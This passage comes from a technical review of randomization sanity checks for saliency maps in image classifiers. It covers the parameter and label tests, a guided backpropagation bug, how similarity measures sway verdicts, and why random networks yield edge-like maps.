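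This calibration shows that a score well above zero is not produced by the formulas alone, but it does not show that a good method should be expected to score zero. Maps from a trained and a random network may resemble each other because both start from the same photograph, whereas a noise mask has nothing in common with the photograph. No calibration in the paper measured how much similarity the shared photograph produces by itself.

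### What happened to each method

In the main example, a photograph of a junco (a small songbird), the verdict depends heavily on the measure.

| Method | By eye, as random weights spread | Signed rank correlation | Other scores | Verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | changes | falls to about 0 | | passes |
| Grad-CAM | changes | | SSIM stays high | passes |
| Guided backpropagation | no change | no change | SSIM stays high | fails |
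| Guided Grad-CAM | no change | no change | SSIM stays high | fails |
| Integrated gradients | bird still visible | falls to about 0 | stay high | mixed |
| Gradient times input | bird still visible | falls to about 0 | stay high | mixed |

The results for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked the clearest, but they later needed correction. Adebayo and colleagues reported that neither method's maps changed for any network, however many layers were randomized. In the independent randomization test, which randomizes one layer at a time, the maps stayed almost the same whichever layer was replaced.

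With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the maps still resembled the originals as measured by unsigned correlation, SSIM and HOG. The signed correlation, however, dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, because the new weights scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a person judging by eye cannot tell a trained network from a random one with the same architecture.

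Saying that the gradient "passes" the test overstates its advantage over these two methods. On Inception v3, the signed correlations of all three methods are the same, so by that measure they are equally sensitive to the weights. But the gradient's map, unlike the other two, does not keep the outline of the bird.

Grad-CAM's pass is also less certain. Adebayo and colleagues described it as sensitive to a lesser extent in the preprint, but in the published conference version they listed it with the gradient among the methods that pass. Its SSIM scores, however, clustered at the top of the chart with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM maps are smooth patches with large empty regions, and SSIM gives a nearly perfect score to any window in which both maps are flat, so the high scores may be weak evidence of whether the patch moved.

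### The fault in the guided backpropagation results

A NIPS reviewer noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the draft's figures looked "pixel for pixel" the same as the guided backpropagation maps next to them. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so it must be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero. In one example, however, Guided Grad-CAM gave weight to the top left corner of the picture, where Grad-CAM gave none. The reviewer also objected that the draft described guided backpropagation as setting activations to zero, when the method sets gradients to zero, and asked whether the implementation was correct.

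The published paper describes the rule correctly, but still reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change on any network. The rule makes that result almost impossible for a network with a random bottom layer. The last step multiplies the signal $T$, passed back from the first layer's ReLUs, by that layer's transposed weights, so the map is $(W^1)^T\,T$, a weighted sum of the first layer's weights. Randomizing $W^1$ therefore changes the map, except by coincidence. In the bottom row of the two-unit example, the map is exactly (1, −2), the random weights of the only active unit.

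Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, repeated the cascade with different software and obtained different guided backpropagation maps. In a footnote, they wrote that they had confirmed a bug in the 2018 implementation, which left the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps unchanged when the early layers were randomized. The reviewer had observed a different fault, that two methods gave the same map, and the two faults may or may not have had the same cause.

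The main finding about guided backpropagation still holds. Sixt and colleagues found that its maps on VGG-16 stayed identical when they randomized the last layer, which alone determines how the network's features become class scores. Adebayo and colleagues likewise state in an erratum in their code repository that the method is still insensitive to the weights of higher layers, though not completely insensitive to the network's weights. Randomizing the lower layers distorts the map, but it still resembles the input photograph even when every weight is random.

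The claim that the maps stay the same regardless of how much of the network is random no longer holds. For these two methods, the results of randomizing early layers independently are equally unreliable. So is a demonstration in the appendix that uses an X-ray from a competition to estimate children's ages from their bones. The guided backpropagation maps for a trained network and a fully random one looked virtually identical, but full randomization includes the early layers that the bug affected. The footnote does not list the gradient, Grad-CAM or integrated gradients among the affected methods.

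Adebayo and colleagues revised the preprint in November 2020, and according to the erratum the updated version corrects the results. Consistent with this, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes guided backpropagation maps as similar at every stage, not identical, and adds that earlier versions of the paper had "even more extreme" results. The conference version and some copies of the preprint still contain the original, stronger claim, so it is easy to quote by mistake.

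### What a failure and a pass allow a user to conclude

If randomizing some of a network's weights does not change a method's maps, the method is unsuitable for tasks that depend on those weights. Given the correction, guided backpropagation therefore cannot show why a network prefers one class to another, since that preference depends on the top layers. It could still serve a task for which only the lower layers or the architecture matter. Adebayo and colleagues allow for this, because even a random network has a structure that suits images, but they would restrict such methods to cases in which knowing the architecture is enough. One reviewer had asked them to change "properties of the model" in the draft to "model parameters", since the architecture is also a property of the model.

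The test's results are clearest when a map either stays the same or loses all resemblance to the original. A partial change is harder to interpret because the test has no threshold for how much a map must change, and the four scores conflict for integrated gradients.

A pass means much less than a failure. One reviewer called passing the test a necessary condition for a method to explain anything about a network's decisions, and another wrote that the test can identify only bad explanations. A procedure that used the weights as the seed for a random number generator would pass, because every change in the weights would produce completely different noise, but its maps would explain nothing. A pass also does not show that the highlighted pixels affect the output, which is what a faithfulness test measures. One reviewer asked whether the two kinds of test agree. Another asked whether methods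 that pass are also easier for people to interpret correctly, which the randomization test cannot answer because it does not involve people using the maps.

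## The label randomization test of 2018

The parameter randomization test compares a trained network with one that has learned nothing. For their second test, Adebayo and colleagues instead shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2, and trained a network until it had memorized the shuffled labels. They then checked whether its saliency maps differed from those of a normally trained network.

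Their example is a set of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. A network trained on this set cannot learn how scans relate to diagnoses. If a saliency method gives the same explanations for this network as for one trained on the real diagnoses, its explanations do not depend on that relationship.

### Networks that memorize random labels

The test is possible only because networks can memorize random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) had shown this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. Moritz Hardt worked on both that paper and the 2018 one. Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on randomly labelled images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A small version of Inception fitted 100% of the random labels but classified only 9.78% of new images correctly, about what guessing achieves. With the true labels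 and the same settings, it classified 85.75% of new images correctly. On ImageNet, Inception v3 fitted 95.20% of a million random labels.

Zhang and colleagues were asking why networks do well on images they have never seen. Since the same architecture can memorize arbitrary labels, limited capacity cannot be the reason. Adebayo and colleagues borrowed the shuffled labels for a different purpose:

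1. Train a network on the true labels.
2. Shuffle the labels across the training images and train a second network of the same architecture until its training accuracy exceeds 95%. On new images, it does no better than guessing.
3. Compute both networks' maps for the same test images, and compare them by eye and by rank correlation, with and without signs.

Shuffling keeps the number of images per label the same. With ten equally common classes, about a tenth of the images keep their correct label by chance. Without the 95% threshold, the network could be barely trained and still close to its random starting weights, which would make the comparison another version of the parameter test.

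### What happened to the maps

Adebayo and colleagues used the two small networks from the parameter test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Their main example is a test image of the digit 0. With shuffled labels, the gradient map and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's patches became more disconnected.

Guided backpropagation failed, though less completely than in the published results of the parameter test. Its map changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have found it plausible. This result does not show the main symptom of the software bug, which had kept maps from changing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* also counts Guided Grad-CAM as a failure.

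Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. Many scores changed sign, but the digit 0 stayed easy to recognize because both methods multiply by the input, which is zero in the background of an MNIST image. Adebayo and colleagues saw similar effects on Fashion MNIST and thought an analyst might mistake such maps for legitimate explanations. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) counts only two methods that fully passed both tests.

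### Do memorizing and classifying need different features?

One reviewer of the draft by Adebayo and colleagues doubted that similar maps count against a method. A network that memorizes has to tell its training images apart, and the features it uses to do this may also help sort images into classes. A correct method would then highlight much the same strokes for both networks. The reviewer still hoped to see some difference. After the authors replied, the reviewer wrote that the paper still lacked a thorough discussion of the label test, and asked for more ImageNet results because MNIST has a special structure.

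Research on random labels gives the objection some support in the layers nearest the input. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, found that first-layer weights line up with the principal components of the data, the directions in which small image patches vary most. They proved this for normally distributed inputs and observed it on CIFAR-10. The weights also lined up this way with true labels, probably because a 3 by 3 pixel patch carries almost no information about the class.

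What a network learns from random labels can help it learn other data later. Maennel and colleagues had VGG-16 memorize random labels for 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and then trained it on 25,000 different ones. It learned the new images faster than an untrained network did, whether their labels were true or random. But with a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, it learned more slowly than the untrained one. They attribute this to the later layers, where neurons had become so specialized that few new images activated them. The benefit may also be small, since *Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training* (2018) reports accuracy gains of only 1% to 5%.

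The evidence from later layers goes against the reviewer's suggestion, at least for the simplest kind of training. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on random CIFAR-10 labels. They classified each test image using the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar outputs at a given layer. Accuracy fell from 36.9% before training to 34.3% after it in the earliest layer they measured, and from 24.2% to 10.5%, close to guessing, in the deepest. Memorizing the random labels had removed class information that was present in the deepest layer's outputs when the weights were still random.

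Data augmentation reverses this result. With augmentation, the network trains on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured versions of each picture. Anagnostidis and colleagues also blended pairs of pictures. The table gives the nearest-neighbour accuracy, in percent, of the features ResNet18 learned.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 16.6 | 4.6 |
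| Random labels | 12.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Random labels, augmentation | 76.2 | 42.7 | 33.4 |
| True labels | 83.6 | 50.5 | 38.3 |
| True labels, augmentation | 91.3 | 68.2 | 46.6 |

They argue that augmentation produces too many pictures to memorize, so the network has to find what the versions of each picture have in common. Those features also help with classification. The reviewer's objection therefore depends on how the tester trains the network. For their convolutional network, Adebayo and colleagues mention weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but not augmentation, so the second row is the closer match. Still, CIFAR-10 photographs are much harder to classify than MNIST digits.

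In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained networks on fully randomized labels, using the same two data sets as the label test. They confirmed that the networks did no better than chance on new images. They then used the true labels to build a simple classifier from the outputs of an inner layer. For each class, it finds the main directions in which those outputs vary, and it assigns a new image to the class whose directions fit best. It reached 95% accuracy on MNIST and 69% on Fashion MNIST. Some of that accuracy probably comes from the images themselves, since a simple classifier can recognize most MNIST digits from the raw pixels. But the result shows that a network can memorize random labels and still keep the digits apart in an inner layer.

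The overlap also exists in the other direction, since features learned for classification can also identify individual images. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on the true ImageNet labels. They also gave each training image a random label and trained one added layer to predict it from the network's final features, without letting this affect the rest of the network. The added layer got about 70% of the random labels right. It could not do so from an untrained network's features, and its accuracy was near zero when it used the features after the transformer's first block.

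Even so, networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels respond differently to new images. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, generated images that strongly activated one class in one network and ran them through others. Networks trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels responded almost identically, even with different architectures, while those trained on random labels responded differently from one another even when only their starting weights differed. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on the same random labels and found that they grew more confident about unseen images but also disagreed more. Across many random starts, the predicted labels for an unseen image were spread evenly over the classes.

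The label test uses such unseen images. Given a test image of a 0, the memorizing network gives an arbitrary answer, while the normal network almost always answers "0". The reviewer's objection is sound if a map is only supposed to show where in the image the usable information lies, because on MNIST that is almost always in and around the strokes, whichever labels the network learned. The objection is much weaker if the map is supposed to show why the network chose one class over another, because the two networks are making different choices.

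The label test may add little to the parameter test for guided backpropagation. The method's maps barely depend on the top layers, and networks trained on true and random labels seem to differ most in their later layers, so its failures on both tests could have the same cause.

The findings on disagreement also make the passes harder to interpret. Two networks that both learned the true labels may have different gradient maps if they started from different random weights. A useful control would be to compare the maps of two normally trained networks and count only the difference beyond that baseline as an effect of the shuffled labels.

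### Why the test stayed on small data sets

The parameter test takes little computing, because a tester can download a trained network and overwrite its weights. The label test requires the training images and a second training run, which takes longer than the first. Attri and Guth measured how many passes through the data their networks needed to reach 95% training accuracy. For large training sets, their fitted curves level off at about 10 passes with true labels and 35 with random ones. They also found that random labels required wider networks as the training set grew.

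The amount of computation is probably not the whole reason, since Zhang and colleagues had already fitted random labels on ImageNet. Memorization can also require changes to the training procedure. Zhang and colleagues ran most of their experiments without the usual techniques that discourage memorization, and AlexNet could not fit random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay switched on. In one run with augmentation by Anagnostidis and colleagues, training made no visible progress for 3,000 passes, then suddenly improved. If a tester switches such techniques off only for the shuffled labels, the two networks differ in more than their labels. Switching them off for both keeps the comparison fair, but the maps then explain a network that few people would use in practice.

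Two later papers that proposed new saliency methods ran the label test on MNIST only. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, trained a version of AlexNet to over 98% accuracy on shuffled labels. The gradient times input map for a 3 still showed the 3. Their own method computes this map for every class. It keeps a pixel with a positive score only if no other class gives it a higher one, and a pixel with a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. For example, a pixel that scores 0.4 for "3" and 0.6 for "5" is removed from the map for "3". With this rule, the shape of the digit disappeared from the map.

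The competition partly explains this success. If the scores for ten classes were random, the chosen class would have the highest or lowest score for only about one pixel in five, so most of the map would be blank. Gupta and Arora pointed out that both tests change the network drastically, and they called for subtler checks.

*GAM* (2021) proposes a method that uses gradients and activation maps to explain classifications and judgements of visual similarity. It reports that the method passed both the parameter test and the label test. The parameter test used ResNet50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, but the label test used LeNet-5, a much smaller network. The published evidence is one example image per test.

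*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes both tests and aims to apply them to pre-trained detectors, which locate and name objects in an image. The parameter test can be run on a pre-trained detector without further training, but the label test requires retraining it on shuffled labels.

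## How signs and similarity measures change the verdict, 2018 to 2026

Both randomization tests compare two maps, so the verdict depends on how the tester scores their similarity. In the workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues used Spearman rank correlation because they considered a map useful mainly for how it ranks the parts of an input. Sundararajan and Taly replied in June 2018 with *A Note about*, arguing that, for integrated gradients on MNIST digits, ranking absolute values gives a high correlation whatever the two networks have learned. They claimed only that the workshop paper had not shown saliency methods to be untrustworthy, not that the methods are trustworthy.

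### Pixels that are zero in every map

Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly 0 for any network, because it multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so the maps for a trained and a random network agree on most pixels, whatever their weights.

Tied pixels share the average of the ranks they occupy. Once the tester takes absolute values, all the zeros tie at the bottom of both orderings, and Spearman correlation counts this as agreement. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the pixels are shared zeros and the other scores are unrelated random numbers. With ranks expressed as fractions of the map's size, the zeros sit at $p/2$ and the other pixels average $(1+p)/2$. This gap adds $p(1-p)/4$ to both the covariance and the variance of the ranks. The random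 order among the other pixels adds $(1-p)^3/12$ to the variance only. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\rho \approx \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

The correlation is about 0.86 when half the pixels are zero in both maps and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect in random positive vectors with 784 entries, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. The correlation exceeded 0.8 when half the entries were zero in both vectors.

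The effect disappears if the scores keep their signs. Random scores are positive about as often as negative, so the zeros get the average rank and add nothing to the covariance. As Sundararajan and Taly randomized the network, the signed correlation over 50 MNIST images fell to 0.

They also kept the absolute values but left out the black pixels. The correlation then dropped sharply as soon as they randomized the output layer, and levelled off at about 0.4. To find out why it did not reach 0, they multiplied the digits by vectors of random numbers and compared the products. The average correlation was 0.424, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437. Two maps that have only the input in common therefore have a correlation of roughly 0.4.

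An eight-pixel image with four black pixels reproduces all three results. Let $u$ and $v$ be the random weights of two linear models. With a black baseline, integrated gradients scores each pixel as its brightness times its weight.

| | Four black pixels | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 | Pixel 7 | Pixel 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness $x$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Weights $u$ | any | 3 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
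| Weights $v$ | any | 5 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Map for $u$ | 0 | 3 | −4 | 6 | −8 |
| Map for $v$ | 0 | 5 | 6 | −3 | −8 |

The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.03 with signs and 0.92 with absolute values. It is 0.40 for the absolute values of the four non-black pixels alone. Different random weights would give different numbers, especially with so few pixels, but the large gap between the signed and unsigned scores is typical.

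### Why the input's shape stays in the map

Shared zeros matter less for photographs, in which few pixels are exactly black. There the similarity comes from the input multiplier. In a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the derivative is $w_i$ at every point between the baseline $x'$ and the input, so

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 w_i\,d\alpha = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

The scores add up to $w \cdot (x - x')$, which equals $f(x) - f(x')$. The NeurIPS paper by Adebayo and colleagues has $w\alpha$ inside the integral instead of $w$, so its scores add up to half this difference, which violates completeness. In the two-pixel model from the shift test, $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$, going from a black image to (1, 0) raises the output from 1 to 3. The correct scores, (2, 0), add up to this change of 2, but the halved scores add up to 1. The mistake doesn't affect rank correlations, because halving every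 score leaves their order unchanged.

Now let the weights be random, with mean 0 and the same spread for every pixel. Averaged over many draws, the signed score of each pixel is 0, but its absolute size is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\text{IG}_i| = |x_i - x'_i|\;\mathbb{E}\,|w_i|$$

This is the image, measured as distance from the baseline and multiplied by a constant. Any single draw gives a noisy copy of it. In a deep network, the average gradient along the path replaces $w_i$, and the multiplier has the same effect.

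Logarithms show how much similarity to expect. They do not change the order of the absolute scores, and they turn each product into a sum, $\log|x_i u_i| = \log|x_i| + \log|u_i|$. For two maps with independent random weights $u$ and $v$ from the same distribution, the correlation between the logarithms is

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(\log|x|)}{\text{Var}(\log|x|) + \text{Var}(\log|u|)}$$

If every stroke pixel had the same brightness, the correlation over non-black pixels would be 0. The value of 0.424 reflects how much brightness varies within MNIST strokes, so another data set would have a different floor.

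In the NeurIPS paper, Adebayo and colleagues tried this on ImageNet photographs. They multiplied each photograph by two random vectors, compared the products, and found that the input still dominated as the noise increased. A reviewer of their draft had expected strong enough noise to break the similarity on photographs, which lack MNIST's black background. But making every entry of a random vector ten times larger does not change the ranks, so the strength of the noise cannot affect a rank correlation. If the random vectors have mean 0, however, the input cannot dominate the signed correlation, which stays near 0.

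The reviewer objected mainly to the multiplier itself because it treats black as special even in photographs, where black means no more than grey or white. Dropping the multiplier would remove the copy of the image, but the scores would no longer add up to the change in the output. A score of 0 for a pixel that equals its baseline is correct for a user who wants to know how much each pixel contributed.

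### Do viewers see the signs?

Sundararajan and Taly argued that taking absolute values made the maps look similar as well as correlate highly. They drew integrated gradients maps for MNIST digits with positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. As they randomized the network, the scores on parts of an 8 changed from positive to negative. The trained network's map highlighted whole strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed.

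They also objected to how software scales maps for display. Stretching each map to the full brightness range hides the sum of its scores, which for integrated gradients approached 0 as the network became random. A viewer who saw the sum next to the picture could tell the trained network from the randomized one.

In the longer paper, Adebayo and colleagues added two-colour maps but kept their conclusion about visual inspection. They acknowledged that scaling hides the total, but argued that this would not affect how people perceive the maps. A casual viewer is likely to notice the outline that survived in their bird example, and many heatmaps show only absolute values.

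Neither side tested this on viewers, and Sundararajan and Taly conceded that how people interpret the difference between a trained and a random network's map needed more work. Until someone measures it, the choice of score should depend on how the map will be used. If a program will use the numbers, the signed correlation is relevant, and integrated gradients passes. The method does badly on the unsigned correlation, which is closer to what a person sees in a heatmap of absolute values.

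### One map, opposite scores

By 2026, testers were using many more similarity measures, and the verdicts could differ even more. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) built a small vision transformer for medical images that divides each image into 196 patches and produces its own map of patch scores, which are all positive and add up to 1. Angelakis fully randomized the parameters and used four measures to compare the maps from before and after on 28 images. The table also includes other methods applied to the same network. Attention Rollout traces attention weights through the transformer's layers, and RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

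| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 | 0.0102 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 | 0.0890 |
| Grad-CAM on patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.0373 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.0210 |
| Attention Rollout with gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 | 0.0000 |
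| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 | 0.0002 |

The network's own map hardly changed when measured by cosine similarity, but rank correlation indicated that its order had become slightly reversed. The top-10% overlap, which is the share of the highest-scoring patches that two maps have in common, was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected from two unrelated orderings. Angelakis concluded that the map depends on the learned parameters and that cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps without negative scores.

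The formula for cosine similarity explains the contradiction. The measure divides $\sum_i a_i b_i$ by the lengths of the two vectors. If both maps have average $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and Pearson correlation $r$, it equals

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\mu^2 + r\sigma^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

When the scores vary little around a positive average, $\mu^2$ is much larger than the other terms, and the cosine is close to 1 whatever $r$ is. For example, (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) are in opposite order, yet their cosine similarity is 0.989. Two sets of scores that vary by about 18% around their average can have a cosine similarity of 0.963 with a correlation of −0.163.

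*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports the same weakness in a different task, matching individual neurons to the concepts they respond to. Adding 1 to every activation reduced the cosine measure's score for finding the right concepts from 0.8985 to 0.0443, while Spearman correlation's score stayed at 0.4233. The paper recommends Pearson correlation, which is cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's average.

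Jensen-Shannon divergence has a similar problem with flat maps. It treats two maps as probability distributions and measures how far they are from their average, so 0 means they are identical. Two nearly uniform maps are both close to that average, even if their small bumps are in different places. This probably explains the divergence of 0.0000 for Attention Rollout with gradients.

Angelakis calls integrated gradients the most clearly sensitive method under all four measures, but the numbers support this only for cosine and Jensen-Shannon divergence. It ranks fifth of six by rank correlation and top-10% overlap, if lower values count as more sensitive. Its overlap of 0.225 is more than twice the chance level, perhaps because the input multiplier favours the same patches in both maps.

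### What each measure responds to

SSIM can also err in the opposite direction, making a map look changed when its ranking is not. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) splits a ReLU network into two simpler networks whose difference equals the original, and uses them for a variant of LRP called SplitLRP. After the last layers were randomized, SplitLRP's maps had a Spearman correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99 with the original maps, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. Someone using SSIM alone could have concluded that the method is sensitive to those layers.

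Differences in scale may explain such a gap. If one map is exactly 2.4 times the other, the ranks are identical, but each of SSIM's two factors is $2 \times 2.4/(1+2.4^2) \approx 0.71$, and their product is about 0.50. Scaling every map to a common range does not always prevent this, because one extreme pixel can compress the other scores in its map. In 2022, Alexander Binder and colleagues raised a separate problem with SSIM on noisy maps.

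HOG similarity between two maps can be high even when their scores are quite different. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports HOG values of about 0.86 after full randomization for LIME and KernelSHAP, although their Spearman correlations were low. For images, both methods usually score whole segments of the photograph. If the segments come from the photograph alone, their borders are in the same places before and after randomization, and HOG detects those borders regardless of which segments score highest.

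Measures that use a threshold depend on where the tester sets it. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) proposes SEAMS, which looks for a soft mask of the pixels that are enough to preserve the network's output. After full randomization, masks for 100 ImageNet photographs had an average Pearson correlation of 0.278 and cosine similarity of 0.357 with the originals. The intersection over union, which divides the area above 0.5 in both masks by the area above 0.5 in either, was 0.042. All three are low, but the last could be so low partly because the random network's masks seldom exceed 0.5. Without a floor like the 0.424 for MNIST, it is also unclear how much of the 0.278 comes from both masks being made from the same photograph.

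| Measure | What raises it | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Signed Spearman | the same order from most negative to most positive | how large the differences are |
| Unsigned Spearman | the same order of sizes, shared zeros, the input multiplier | signs |
| Pearson | high and low scores in the same places, with extreme scores counting most | a constant added to a map, or a change of scale |
| Cosine | as Pearson, and also a large positive average in both maps | a change of scale |
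| Top-10% overlap | the same highest-scoring places | all other places |
| Jensen-Shannon similarity | the same share of the total in each place | the total itself |
| SSIM | the same local brightness, contrast and pattern | the order of scores across the whole map |
| HOG | edges in the same places and directions | which regions score highest |

Some similarity measures penalize differences most heavily where both maps have low values. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) uses one of these, chi-square similarity, to compare saliency maps with records of where people look. With the usual formula, $(P-Q)^2/(P+Q)$ at each pixel, a difference of 0.01 counts ten times as much where the two values add up to 0.02 as where they add up to 0.2.

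A tester can also compare the calculations behind two maps instead of the maps themselves. *Playing the network backward* describes the backward pass as a game in which two players trace paths from the output to the input, and the map records where the paths end. For one version of the game, the paper bounds how much the paths in the original network overlap with those in a copy where one layer's weights are replaced by random numbers. If there are ten layers from the randomized layer up to the output, and each neuron in them is active with probability at most one half, the expected overlap of paths that reach the input is at most $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. The pixel maps can still be similar, because different paths can end at the same pixels. The paper concludes that a map is not adequate for debugging a network just because the calculation behind it is sensitive to the weights.

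## Why untrained networks produce maps that look like edge drawings

Similarity scores can show that a random network's map resembles a trained network's, but not why. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the resemblance comes from multiplying by the input. Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input, yet its map for a fully random network still shows the outlines in the photograph. In 2018, researchers offered explanations ranging from a visual comparison to a mathematical proof.

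### A drawing made without a network

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. A simple one takes each pixel's brightness and subtracts that of the pixel to its left, which gives zero in flat areas and a large number at a vertical outline. It uses no weights, labels or classes.

Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector's output with saliency maps of a trained Inception v3 for three photographs, and some of the maps looked very similar to the detector's output. The closest matches by SSIM came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which also changed least in the randomization tests. Adebayo and colleagues also removed everything but the edges from a photograph and computed the maps again. The new maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much like those for the full photograph.

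"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" warns of confirmation bias: an edge detector outlines a bird regardless of the network's answer, but a viewer may still mistake that outline for the reason behind the answer.

This comparison shows that the maps resemble edge drawings but doesn't explain why. A reviewer of the draft by Adebayo and colleagues found the maps only somewhat similar to an edge detector's output, and noted that the differences could reflect the network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* overstates the evidence when it calls guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "essentially edge detectors". Nie and colleagues compared guided backpropagation on a trained VGG-16 with the detector that subtracts from each pixel its left-hand neighbour. The pictures looked very similar at first glance, but the detector marked every horizontal change in brightness, while guided backpropagation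 left out parts of the background. That selection must come from the network, because a detector without weights cannot make it.

### One filter, one ReLU and a sum

To find a mechanism, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small network. It slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results:

$$\ell(x) = \sum_{i,j}\text{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big)$$

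Each pixel lies under the filter at nine positions. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 if it is not. An active unit passes back the filter weight that was multiplied by the pixel, and an inactive unit passes back nothing, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

In this formula, the pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active, and the pixel's brightness does not appear. For a given filter, the gradient can therefore take at most $2^9 = 512$ values. Inside a uniform region, every unit has the same input and therefore the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient.

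A single row of pixels gives a numerical example. Its brightness steps from 1 to 5, and the values at each end continue unchanged beyond the row. The filter is (1, −2, 0.5), so the unit at pixel $i$ computes $x_{i-1} - 2x_i + 0.5x_{i+1}$.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −6.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
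| Active | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, filter (−1, 2, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the flat parts, the filter outputs −0.5 times the brightness, so the units there are off. Only the unit at pixel 4 fires, so the gradient is zero except at the three pixels it covers. Reversing the filter's signs turns on every unit except that one. The flat parts then have a gradient of 0.5 instead of 0, but the step still stands out.

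The filter is an imperfect edge detector, however. A step from 1 to 50 activates the same unit and gives the same map as a step from 1 to 5, whereas subtracting neighbouring values would give 49 for the first step and 4 for the second. A step from 1 to 1.5 activates no unit and leaves no mark on the map. One reviewer of the draft by Adebayo and colleagues called the analysis "rather hand wavy" and pointed to vegetation in front of a lighthouse, where the maps did not look like an edge detector's output.

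Another reviewer objected that such a network does little more than detect edges and pool the results, so edges in its map may be correct. The objection holds for this network. Slightly brightening pixel 4 lowers the output by twice the increase in brightness, and slightly brightening pixel 7 doesn't change the output, as the map indicates.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient also give identical maps in this example, because the sum sends the value 1 back to every unit and leaves no negative values for the guided rule to discard. In a deeper network, the units receive different values from above, some positive and some negative. The plain gradient then gives neighbouring pixels in a flat region different scores, and the resulting speckle hides the edges. Adebayo and colleagues wrote only that a similar principle might apply to stacked layers. Explaining why guided backpropagation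 still produces a clean picture in deeper networks requires a different argument.

### The average of the filters that a patch activates

Nie and colleagues offered an explanation using a basic network with one convolutional layer of $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. All the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

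Let $y$ be one patch of the image, written as a list of the $p$ numbers under a filter, and let $V_i$ be the weight that connects filter $i$ at this position to the chosen logit. Up to scaling, the backward pass gives the patch

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(V_i)\,[w_i^Ty>0]\,w_i$$

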